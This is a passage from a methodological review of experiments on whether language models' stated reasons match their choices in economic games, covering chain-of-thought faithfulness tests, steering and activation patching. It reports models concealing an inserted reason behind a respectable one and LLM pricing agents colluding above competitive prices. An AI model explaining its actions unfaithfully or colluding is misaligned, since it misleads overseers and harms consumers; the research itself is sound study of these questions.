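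The two reports in the table at the start of this section would be a good basis for an experiment on the split games. Each model would also play without any figures, and with an unrelated number such as a participant code, because a model's answer may move towards any number in the prompt. A dictator version with several invented averages would remove prediction as an explanation. If gifts changed with those averages but not with the participant code, the model would be treating the averages as a norm or as a hint about the desired answer. Telling the model that the researcher has no preferred answer might make the second explanation less likely, although it could also draw attention to the idea of a desired answer.

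The experiment should separately measure what the model has memorised. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a paper's reference and main claim, but not its data, and has to state the size of the effect. An answer very close to the published value counts as a sign of possible memorisation. A researcher could ask each model, in a new conversation, what people give on average in the dictator game. If a model answers 28% but gives half when it plays, it can produce the figure but is not copying it.

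The invented averages might also reveal that a model has recognised the game and remembers the experimental results. A model told that people give away 60% on average may write in its reasoning text that experiments usually find much less, even if the information doesn't change how much it gives.

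## Predicting a choice from the reasons in the same response

Most of the evidence so far on whether a model's reasons match its choices comes from a few quoted replies. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested this on thousands of choices. They had models explain each choice before making it, used another model to label the values in each explanation, and measured how well the labels predicted the choices.

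### From sentences to labels

The October 2024 revision of the paper covers eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four Llama models and two from Mistral. In the basic dictator game, the model chooses between two options, B1 and B2. Each option sets a payoff for the model and one for another player, A. Every payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, which makes 240 games, excluding those with two identical options. Each model played every game five times.

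Leng and Yuan instructed the model to reason briefly, step by step, in one field and then to put B1 or B2 in another. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to a low 0.2.

In one of three variations, the model learned whether A belonged to its own group, for example by coming from the same hometown. In the other two, an earlier choice by A had helped or hurt either the model (direct reciprocity) or a third person (indirect reciprocity).

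GPT-4o, which was not one of the eight models, then labelled each sentence of the reasoning, using a codebook that defined values such as self-interest, altruism and fairness, with an example of each. Every sentence got one value, or the label "understanding" if it only restated the instructions. Leng and Yuan refined the procedure until the labels agreed with human coding. They then had a research assistant check 100 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning, but they report no error rate for this check. The experiments produced roughly 100,000 replies, and a sample of 100 would contain few examples of a rare label such as competition.

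The codebook is a bigger problem. It defines altruism as concern for the well-being of others above oneself, but its example is "By choosing B1, A will get more in their payoff." That sentence only describes the game, and a selfish model could write it while comparing its options. If GPT-4o followed the example, the labels partly record which payoffs a reply discusses. This could explain why the self-interest label is so common in the basic game, where it appears in nearly all of Llama 3 8B's replies. In *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior*, a McCombs School of Business article about the research, Leng herself stresses that the "values" are simply strings of text.

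### How well the labels predict the choice

For each reply, Leng and Yuan coded each value as 1 if the reasoning mentioned it and 0 if not. They gave these codes and the game's payoffs to XGBoost, a program that learns to classify cases by combining many small decision trees. They trained it on some games and tested it on others. The table shows the proportion of choices it predicted correctly.

| Model | Basic game | Group identity | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
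|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.919 | 0.849 | 0.786 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.778 | 0.872 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.800 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.915 | 0.870 | 0.834 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.924 | 0.884 | 0.825 | 0.852 |

Only 9 of the 32 accuracy figures exceed 90%, although Leng and Yuan report accuracy above 90% for most games and models. GPT-4 has the highest figure in the table (in the basic game) and the third lowest (in direct reciprocity). Leng and Yuan also find that the more advanced models are consistently more predictable, which is true except for GPT-4 in direct reciprocity and Mixtral in indirect reciprocity. Each scores slightly below the weaker model in its family.

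### What the payoffs could predict alone

The classifier sees the payoffs as well as the stated values, and the paper reports no result for the payoffs alone. Without that baseline, the 0.978 for GPT-4 doesn't measure how much its reasons contribute. The stated values would add less than 3 points if the payoffs alone predicted 95% of GPT-4's choices, but almost 28 points if the payoffs predicted 70%.

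The payoffs alone probably predict many of the choices. In 168 of the 240 basic games, one option is at least as good for both players and better for at least one of them. For example, B1 might pay each player 400 points and B2 might pay each 600. A selfish player, an altruist and someone who wanted the largest total would all choose B2, so an observer can predict the choice without reading any reasons. The players' interests conflict only in the other 72 games.

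Average accuracy across the eight models is 91% in the basic game, 82% for direct reciprocity and 84% for indirect reciprocity. The reciprocity experiments leave out the games in which one option pays both players more. Those games are easy, so they could have raised the basic score if the classifier's data included them. But in the reciprocity experiments the model also has information about what A did earlier, which the paper does not list among the classifier's inputs.

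Leng and Yuan took two precautions, but neither replaces the missing baseline. They kept all replies to the same game together, in either the training data or the test data. This stops the classifier from memorising a model's choice in a particular game, but a rule such as "choose the larger total" would still work in new games. They also report AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random prosocial choice above a random selfish one. For GPT-4, the AUC is 0.996 in the basic game and 0.858 in direct reciprocity. A classifier that always guesses the more common choice gets only 0.5, but one that uses the payoffs could score highly without using any reasons.

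### When the reasoning names the option

The reasoning may also state the decision. A model might write, "B2 gives us more points in total, so I will choose B2," and then put B2 in the answer field. Anyone can predict that answer from the words "I will choose B2" without considering the reason about total points.

The classifier's input records that the reply mentioned total welfare but leaves out the words "I will choose B2". The classifier can still calculate from the payoffs which option has the larger total, so the label may indirectly reveal the announced decision.

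The same concern applies to Leng and Yuan's diagrams of GPT-4's reasoning. They collected 200 replies to a single prompt, at a higher temperature of 1, and traced the order in which values such as cooperation and self-interest appeared. The model chose between B1, which gave it 800 points and player A 400, and B2, which gave it 600 and A 800. Leng and Yuan observe that the last value before the answer seems especially important. In the version where A belonged to the model's own group, they highlight one branch with cooperation, where all six replies chose B2, and one with self-interest, where all five chose B1. However, a model is also most likely to state its choice at the end of its reasoning.

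A stricter test would label only the sentences that come before the first sign of a preference for B1 or B2. Any accuracy above the payoffs-only baseline would then have to come from something other than the stated choice.

### How much a mention changes the choice

Leng and Yuan also estimated the effect of each value separately, with a regression that compares replies to the same prompt:

P(prosocial choice) = φ₁ × w₁ + φ₂ × w₂ + … + η

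Here w₁ is 1 if the reply mentions the first value and 0 if it doesn't, and φ₁ is the resulting change in the probability of a prosocial choice. The other values work the same way. The last term, η, is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each prompt. It accounts for everything that stays the same across replies to that prompt, including the payoffs.

Suppose a model gives ten replies to one prompt, and five of them mention total welfare. The model chooses the prosocial option in four of those five replies and in two of the other five. The difference is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. The regression averages such differences over all the prompts while holding the other labelled values constant.

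In the basic game, mentioning total welfare raised the probability of a prosocial choice by about 30 percentage points in both GPT models and both Llama 3 models, and by about 16 in Mistral 7B. Mentioning self-interest lowered it by 15 to 25 points in the GPT models. In direct reciprocity, mentioning a wish to repay kindness raised the probability of a prosocial choice by 16 to 42 points in every model except GPT-4. GPT-4's choices were much harder to predict in that game than in the basic one.

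A prompt contributes to an estimate only if some of its replies mention the value and others do not. With five replies at a low temperature, many prompts probably contribute nothing. The 30 points therefore describe the games where the model's reasons varied, and the effect might differ in games where it always gave the same reason.

The definition of a prosocial choice also makes some of the results hard to interpret. When the players' interests conflict, the prosocial option is the one that pays A more. If B1 pays each player 200 points, while B2 pays A 600 and the model nothing, equal payoffs favour B1 and the larger total favours B2, but only B2 counts as prosocial. A model that writes about fairness and chooses equal payoffs has acted on its stated reason, yet the regression counts its choice as selfish. A more informative measure would be whether the model chose the option that its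 stated value favours.

### Is the effect causal?

Leng and Yuan argue that the effects of mentioning a value are causal. The prompt can influence both the reasons and the choice, but their regression holds the prompt fixed, and the remaining differences between replies come from random token sampling.

When a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, how often it chooses B2 varies with the reasons it gives before the answer. If the reasoning text had no influence, B2 would be equally common whatever the reasons were, so something in the text must affect the choice.

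The reasons in a response can predict its choice even if the values they mention did not influence that choice. For example, a model's first token might happen to be "B2" in one reply and "B1" in another. If each reply goes on to describe the advantages of the option it named and then chooses it, the first might mention B2's larger total and the second the model's own higher payoff under B1. Mentions of total welfare would then predict B2 and mentions of self-interest would predict B1, even if the choice depended only on which option the model happened to discuss first.

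The same problem arises if the model states its choice before justifying it, because the justification may not have affected the choice. Controlling for other stated values in the regression doesn't help, because the codebook has no label for which option a reply discusses first or already favours. To isolate the effect of the stated value, a researcher would have to edit only the sentence that mentions it.

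Even a real effect within one game would not show that the reason still holds when the game changes. The classifier is tested on new games, but it also sees the reasons the model gave in those games. Suppose GPT-4 mentions total welfare and chooses B2 when B2 has the larger total. The payoffs then change so that B1 has the larger total, and GPT-4 mentions A's needs and chooses B2 again. The classifier could predict both choices correctly, although the first reason implied that GPT-4 would switch to B1.

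A researcher could check this with the existing replies, because many of the 240 games differ in only one payoff. They could take the replies that mention only total welfare, find the games that differ by one payoff and in which the other option has the larger total, and count how often the choice switches. Retraining could provide another check, since the journal version of the paper, *SUVA*, reports that further training can systematically change the models' social preferences. If training changed a model's choices but not the values it mentioned, those values would be a poor explanation of the choices.

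### Emotion words in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used a different method to connect reasons with choices. In their game, one player divides $30 with another while the model watches. The model has $10 of its own and can either accept the split or pay up to $9 to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Punishing never earns the model money, so Liu and colleagues asked whether negative emotion explains why it punishes.

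Researchers counted the words about unfairness in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text and used a standard dictionary to count its emotion words. When R1 punished, its text averaged 8.3 anger words and 2.4 unfairness words, compared with 4.9 and 0.8 when it accepted the split. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain these increases, because the text contained fewer positive words when R1 punished.

They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. It multiplies two slopes. The first is how much negative emotion words increase with unfairness words, and the second is how much punishment increases with negative emotion words when unfairness words stay the same. Both slopes were positive. Liu and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning reproduces a human pattern in which unfairness causes negative emotion, which leads to punishment.

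This is weaker evidence of influence than Leng and Yuan's regression, because it compares replies to different splits and different costs of punishing. A very unequal split could make both angry words and punishment more likely without the words affecting the decision. The instructions could do the same, since they described any split other than $15 each as "not absolutely fair". Also, if the dictionary treats "unfair" or "punish" as a negative emotion word, a calm argument for punishment will be counted as emotional.

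R1 also used more negative words after punishing in earlier rounds, and was then more likely to punish again. Liu and colleagues describe this as a cumulative emotional effect, but they had given each simulated player a persona with its own scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. A persona that is quick to condemn unfairness would use more negative words and punish more often throughout the game, even if no emotion built up.

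### Ratings that match the choice but barely change it

The study also asked four models to rate their mood from −100 to 100 before they chose. A classifier given the split, the cost and the emotion ratings predicted 88% to 99% of the models' choices, compared with 77% of people's. Liu and colleagues used a method called SHAP to divide the credit for these predictions among the inputs, and it assigned mood about 43% for o3-mini and 41% for R1. But the ratings depend on the split, which makes the credit hard to divide, so these shares do not show how much accuracy would fall without the ratings.

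Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking for ratings. Overall, asking for ratings made punishment more likely. The table compares this effect with two measures of how closely the ratings matched the choices. The last column shows how much larger the effect was in the models than in people, in log-odds. An increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds of punishment by about 2.7.

| Model | Correlation between mood and punishment | Size of the effect mediated by mood | Extra effect of asking for ratings |
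|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.078 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.018 | +1.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.005 | +1.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.003 | +4.46 |

The order of the models is reversed in the last column. o3-mini's ratings matched its choices most closely, but asking for them affected its choices least. Possibly o3-mini and R1, which are trained to reason, had settled on a choice before they wrote the rating and then gave a rating that suited it. GPT-3.5 wrote its rating first, so the rating could still influence the choice. The columns need not agree, because asking for a mood is not the same as changing it. But the reversal is a reason not to treat a large mediated effect as a measure of influence.

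The sample answers in the prompts also complicate the comparison. The prompt that asked for ratings gave an example with a mood of −33, a decision to punish, and a mood of 24 afterwards. The prompt without ratings also used punishment as its example, but gave no moods. All the models except GPT-3.5 reported a greater improvement in mood after punishing than after accepting, which matches the example. Gao and colleagues had found that models' answers cluster around the samples in a prompt. Repeating the experiment with a sample that pairs a bad mood with accepting the split would show how much of the apparent link between emotion and punishment came from the example.

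## What models choose when they give no reasons

Leng and Yuan compared replies that gave different reasons for the same decision. Researchers can also give a model the same game twice, once telling it to reason or explain before choosing and once telling it to return only the choice, and compare the results.

### What the comparison can settle

Suppose a model offers $5 in the ultimatum game whether or not it is told to reason, and when it reasons, it writes about the risk of refusal. The written reasoning may have no effect on the offer, since the model offers $5 without it. But the stated reason could still be faithful, because the risk of refusal may lead the model to offer $5 even when it doesn't write about that risk.

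Suppose the model offers $5 when it gives only a number, and $3 after reasoning about refusals. Either the instruction to reason or the text it produced has changed the choice. The risk of refusal is a reason to offer more, so it is unlikely to have lowered the offer. The instruction may have made the game look like an exam question with a correct answer, or something else in the text may have lowered the offer.

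Comparing average offers can miss the effect of reasoning. If reasoning raises half of the offers from $5 to $7 and lowers the other half to $3, the average stays at $5 although every offer has changed.

### A short rationale before the offer

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, using ten models whose trained parameters are public. Some prompts asked for an answer with only a field for the offer, while others asked for a "rationale" field before it.

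In the dictator game, asking for a rationale changed the average offer by less than 4 percentage points in nine of the ten models and raised it by about 6 in the tenth, Mistral Small 3.1. Other changes to the wording had much larger effects. The same model offered about 43 percentage points more when the prompt told it that it was player A than when the prompt asked it to help player A decide. But the second prompt also stated that player A wanted as many points as possible, so the difference can't be attributed to the change of role alone.

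The rationales often don't fit the game. In this version, the other player can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so a refusal costs the dictator nothing. Phi 4 and Gemma 3 nevertheless gave reasons that fit the ultimatum game. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of about that size. Gemma 3, which offered zero or close to it, wrote that it was betting on the other player accepting something rather than nothing.

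Getting the offer accepted is a bad reason in this game, but it could still be Phi 4's real reason if the model treated the game as the ultimatum game. Its offers barely changed when it gave no rationale, so it would have to make the same mistake in those answers too.

Writing a rationale made much more difference in one disguised version of the game. The prompt described a seller of Japanese yen who could offer the buyer a discount and would get the full value elsewhere if the buyer declined. OLMo 2 suggested a discount of about 39% when it returned only a number, and about 17% when it wrote a rationale first. Writing the rationale may have led it to factor in that the seller loses nothing if the buyer declines, but the drop alone can't confirm that.

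### Step-by-step reasoning in a public goods game

A rationale of a sentence or two leaves a model little room to reason. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reason at greater length in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four, so each contribution gives every player 50 points. Contributing therefore leaves a player with 50 fewer points than keeping them, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

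In the step-by-step condition, GPT-4o had to fill in a list with a set number of reasoning steps and then state its conclusion. Li and Shirado asked again whenever the list had the wrong length. Without the list, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Its contribution rate fell by roughly 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. In one five-step reply, it clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and finally considered uncertainty and self-interest.

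In the reflection condition, the model answered and then received a second prompt: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered the contribution rate by 57.7%, to about 40%.

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, so something about the procedures changed GPT-4o's choices, though the argument in the text may not be the cause. The list required a structured format, while the ordinary replies were plain text. The reflection prompt directed attention to outcomes, and a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. A prompt that asked only for a second answer would show how much of the effect comes from asking twice. The ordinary condition also let GPT-4o explain itself, so it wasn't strictly a test of answers without reasons.

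Changing the multiplier would test the appeal to self-interest more directly. If the experimenter multiplied contributions by five instead of two, players would get back 125 points for every 100 they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute. If a model gave self-interest as its reason and still kept its points, its choice would contradict that reason.

### Reasoning models as dictators and responders

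Li and Shirado also compared models that write reasoning text by default with similar models that do not. They ran each game 100 times per model. The table shows the average share given in the dictator game and the lowest share accepted in the ultimatum game.

| Models compared | Given, without reasoning | Given, with reasoning | Lowest accepted, without reasoning | Lowest accepted, with reasoning |
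|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0% | 32.1% | 20.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50.0% | 9.9% | 27.5% | 21.2% |

All five reasoning models gave less in the dictator game than their non-reasoning counterparts. The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the most informative, because each compares a single model with its reasoning on and off. The other pairs are separate models, which Li and Shirado assume share most of their training. All these models are now several generations old.

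Similar drops in the average can come from very different changes in behavior. o1 gave nothing in 16% of games. If it gave half in the other 84%, its average would be 42.0% with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, which matches the paper's figures. So o1 apparently gave the same answer as GPT-4o most of the time and chose the selfish solution in the rest. Someone who knew only the average would wrongly expect o1 to give slightly less than GPT-4o in most games.

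DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 points, so nearly all of them moved. They clustered around 28%, the average for people. R1's minimum acceptable offer of 22% is also close to that of people, who often refuse less than about 20%. R1 may have been reasoning its way to what people do on average. Li and Shirado have published their data, so one could start to check this by searching R1's replies for references to human experiments.

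Li and Shirado tentatively suggest instead that training on human feedback teaches models to be generous, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A player who mainly wants to avoid falling behind would give little as a dictator and would refuse low offers as a responder, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. This fits R1 and Claude but not o1 or Qwen, which accepted lower offers when they reasoned.

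Self-interest doesn't fit every result either. In the public goods game, o1 contributed somewhat more often when the players started with more points, although a player ends up with more points by keeping them, whatever the starting amount.

In the Phi 4 family, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on how the game is worded. When the prompt spoke to the model directly, as in "a pot must be divided between us", Phi 4 offered an average of about 54%, while its two reasoning versions offered 34% and 36%. When the prompt described a game between players A and B and told the model it was A, all three offered between 44% and 47% on average. These averages are sums of coefficients from Cook and colleagues' regression.

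### Finding what moves a bare number

If a model returns only a number, researchers have no text to compare with the choice, but they can look for causes inside the model. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which they told to divide $100 and answer only with an integer.

They measured the model's gift from the probabilities it assigned to the next token. They took the ten most likely tokens, discarded any that weren't valid amounts, and averaged the rest, weighted by probability. For example, if 50 has a probability of 80% and 40 and 0 have 10% each, the average gift is $44.

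The researchers then added one word to the prompt, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% when described as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish, compared with 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. Most of the difference comes from the word "selfish", since "generous" raised giving by less than 3 points.

The model processes a prompt through 32 layers. After each layer, its state at a given token is a long list of numbers that mixes many signals together. The sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the list, and a strength, which varies with the prompt.

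Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's state at the end of the selfish prompt from its state at the end of the generous one and measured how far the difference pointed in each feature's direction. If a state had only two numbers, it might be (5, 2) for the generous prompt and (1, 2) for the selfish one, a difference of (4, 0). A feature that points along the first number would then score 4, and one that points along the second would score 0.

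They repeated this with eight variations, which used other sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only the features whose scores had the same sign every time, and selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, about 0.024% of the model's features.

A feature may score high because the word "selfish" activates it, even if it has no effect on how much the model gives. Zhang and colleagues tested for an effect with activation patching. They gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of some features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. If the model then gave less, those features influenced the amount.

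They overwrote two groups of about 330 features each. One group was relatively active on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. Overwriting it lowered giving by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. The other group was relatively active on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and overwriting it lowered giving by only 1 point. Overwriting a random group of the same size, drawn from the selected features in neither group, lowered giving by 0.6 points.

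The model wrote no steps in this experiment, yet its answer depended on features that are also active when it solves multi-step problems. So a number given without written reasoning can come from some of the same internal processes as one given with it. This is one way a written reason could be accurate without affecting the choice.

Zhang and colleagues also found that overwriting features linked to words such as "zero" and "split" substantially changed how much the model gave, while overwriting those linked to words such as "sad" and "hate" had little effect. So "I would feel bad about keeping it all" would be a doubtful explanation for its gifts. However, a feature linked to "sad" may not represent anything like sadness.

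Finally, they combined the differences in both groups into a single direction and pushed the model along it while it answered the neutral prompt:

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α moved the gifts towards half, and a negative α moved them towards zero. The same push also changed what the model did in other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the push did not simply produce larger numbers.

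Oddly, the unsteered model gave away 46.4% as a dictator but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where the money triples and some of it may come back. Generosity cannot explain both choices. A wish for equal payoffs would reduce the transfer, but only to 25%, assuming the receiver starts with nothing and returns nothing.

### Inequality aversion in a disguised game

Cook and colleagues inferred motives from the models' choices. They fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to each model's dictator offers, with a random term to allow for variation between answers. The estimated weight on guilt, meaning the dislike of being ahead, was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and about 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not fit Gemma 3, because it always offered zero. The human estimates they cite for guilt and envy are between 0.4 and 0.5, so they conclude that most of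 the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

The estimates are hard to take literally. If a player with a guilt of 2 has $10 and the other player has nothing, burning a dollar loses $1 but removes $2 of guilt, so the player would rather destroy the dollar than keep it. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by assuming that guilt is below 1. The high values may only reflect how tightly the offers cluster around half, and a focal point would produce the same cluster.

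A better test is what Cook and colleagues call prompt masking, which changes the story but keeps the payoffs. In one masked version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a holding, and receives its full value if the buyer declines. A 50% discount divides the value equally, just as a gift of half does in the original game. If a model's choice depended only on the two payoffs, it would offer the same share in both versions.

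Most models offered less in the disguised versions. Llama 4's offers fell to zero in the currency versions. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered around half in the ordinary game, but their answers ranged from 6% to 22% in two versions about a landlord reducing the rent. One of the rent prompts asked what the landlord would do, not what he should do, so some of those answers are predictions rather than choices.

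There were exceptions in both directions. Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about 53% for an acquaintance buying yen, and Gemma 3's offers rose from zero to about 13% in the rent versions.

An aversion to unequal payoffs cannot explain these changes, because the payoffs stayed the same. Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' reasoning text that the disguise works at least partly by leading models away from what they know about research on dictator and ultimatum games. The disguise may also change what models consider fair. The market price is usually a fair price for currency, so a trader who offers no discount has not treated the buyer badly. A model could consistently consider an even split fair in the dictator game and the full market price fair in a sale. Its idea of fairness would then depend on the custom for each situation rather than on a desire for equal payoffs.

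### Whether the reasons move with the choice

Cook and colleagues also steered models with what they call control vectors. They wrote pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They took the difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts and added a multiple of it in later runs. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not break the difference down into features.

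The control vector came from the trading prompts, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards "rational" moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards "fair" moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the push was extremely strong.

Neither study reports whether steering the model's choice also changes its stated reason. Zhang and colleagues allowed the model to answer only with an integer. Cook and colleagues collected rationales in other parts of their study, but their control-vector results cover only offer sizes.

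Their experiment with personas shows that a reason can change while the offer stays much the same. They gave the models fictional identities with details such as age, occupation and home town. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45% and wrote that the offer fitted its professional values. Yet the personas' characteristics explained at most about 5% of the variation in this model's offers, so Kathleen's profession probably made little difference to the amount. Gemma 3 was the only model whose offers depended heavily on the persona, which accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

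Steering could provide a stricter test, because the researcher knows what changed the choice. If steering lowered a model's offer from $5 to $1, a reason given afterwards would prove little, because the model could fit it to the $1 offer.

Leaving the push on and asking for the reason before the offer would be more informative. If the model wrote that an equal split is fair and then offered $1, its reason would have left out what lowered the offer. If the reason became selfish too, the push might have lowered the offer by changing the reason, or it might have changed each separately. The researcher could test this by giving the selfish reason to the same model without the push and checking whether it still offers $1.

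## Changing the reasoning text and planting unmentioned influences

Telling a model to give no reasons removes all of them at once, so a changed offer doesn't show which one mattered. To test specific reasons, researchers can edit the reasoning text and have the model answer from the edited version. They can also plant something in the prompt that shifts the answer and check whether it appears in the reasoning text. Both methods come from work on quiz questions, and few studies have used them in economic games.

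### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests after reasoning step by step, typically for about four sentences.

In one experiment, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for its answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, it did not need the last three. In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share of the population with at least four was 7.2%. When the edited reasoning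 gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text.

| Test | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
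| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer however its reasoning was altered. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly raised accuracy, so reasoning can influence a choice without improving it. On seven of the eight tests, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the large one to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may already be confident of the answer and so rely less on its written reasoning.

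They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not raise accuracy, and with a paraphrase, which left accuracy about the same. The benefit of reasoning therefore came from its content, not from the extra computation or the exact wording. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, found that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had first split the question into smaller ones.

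All these models are now old. Lanham and colleagues also point out that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful.

### Inserting a reason when no answer is correct

An equal split isn't a correct answer in the way that 7.2% is. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions that also have no single correct answer, such as a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which the models almost always included one item, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then started the model's reasoning text with an instruction to leave that item out.

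The inserted sentence gave a reason for not mentioning Einstein, either a hostile one, such as hatred of humans, or a mild one, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups. The model was then asked why it had not mentioned him. The last two columns show how often it gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Included the item, nothing inserted | Included it, hostile reason | Included it, mild reason | Disclosed the hostile reason | Disclosed the mild reason |
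|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text changed the answers by 56 to 93 percentage points. But each insertion contained a decision ("I should avoid Einstein") as well as a reason. The larger Qwen model left out the item about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humans or a worry about pseudoscience. Its answers may have depended mostly on the decision and little on the reason.

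The disclosure rates are evidence against trusting an explanation that a model gives afterwards. The models usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a diverse list, instead of the inserted one. However, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only after replies that had left out the item, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 replies. If they asked it every time, they sometimes asked R1 why it had omitted an item that it had included.

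### Edited plans in a pricing game

The closest experiment in an economic game is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two model agents each set prices for a different firm over 300 periods. Each agent receives past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. It also writes plans and insights, which it reads in the next period.

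A few of the sentences in these plans were about avoiding a price war. To test whether such sentences raised prices, Fish and colleagues rewound completed games to an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about preventing a price war. They also erased its insights, which might have contradicted the new plan. The agent then set its price again. Over 3,024 runs, the price rose by an average of about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. In 4,032 further runs, they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor, and the price fell by about the same amount.

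Erasing the insights makes each result harder to interpret on its own, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. But they erased the insights at the same points in the same games in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions, and the content of the plans must have made a difference.

The effect also depended on what the agent was already inclined to do. One version of the instructions stressed long-run profit and led to high prices, while another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. The price-war sentence raised prices almost three times as much under the second version as under the first. Under the first, the agents may already have been avoiding price wars without writing about them. So a small effect can mean that the inserted reason was already influencing the choice.

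As in the experiment with lists, the inserted sentences included a suggested action as well as a reason. One was advice to avoid drastic price cuts because they could start a price war. A sentence that only stated the risk of a price war would have been a better test of the reason.

The plan edits date from autumn 2024. Fish and colleagues have since found that GPT-5.2 also sets prices above the competitive level. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 set higher prices under the first version of the instructions than under the second, though few games reached the monopoly price. These results confirm the pattern in prices, but not the effect of editing a plan.

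Studies of bargaining have added reasoning without editing what the model wrote. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), prompting GPT-4o to think about its opponent's costs and likely moves raised its score from 1.12 to 1.64 in bargaining over a single product. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a form that agents complete before each turn, in which they name something to concede and something to demand in return. Both methods change the instructions along with the reasoning, so they cannot isolate the effect of a particular reason.

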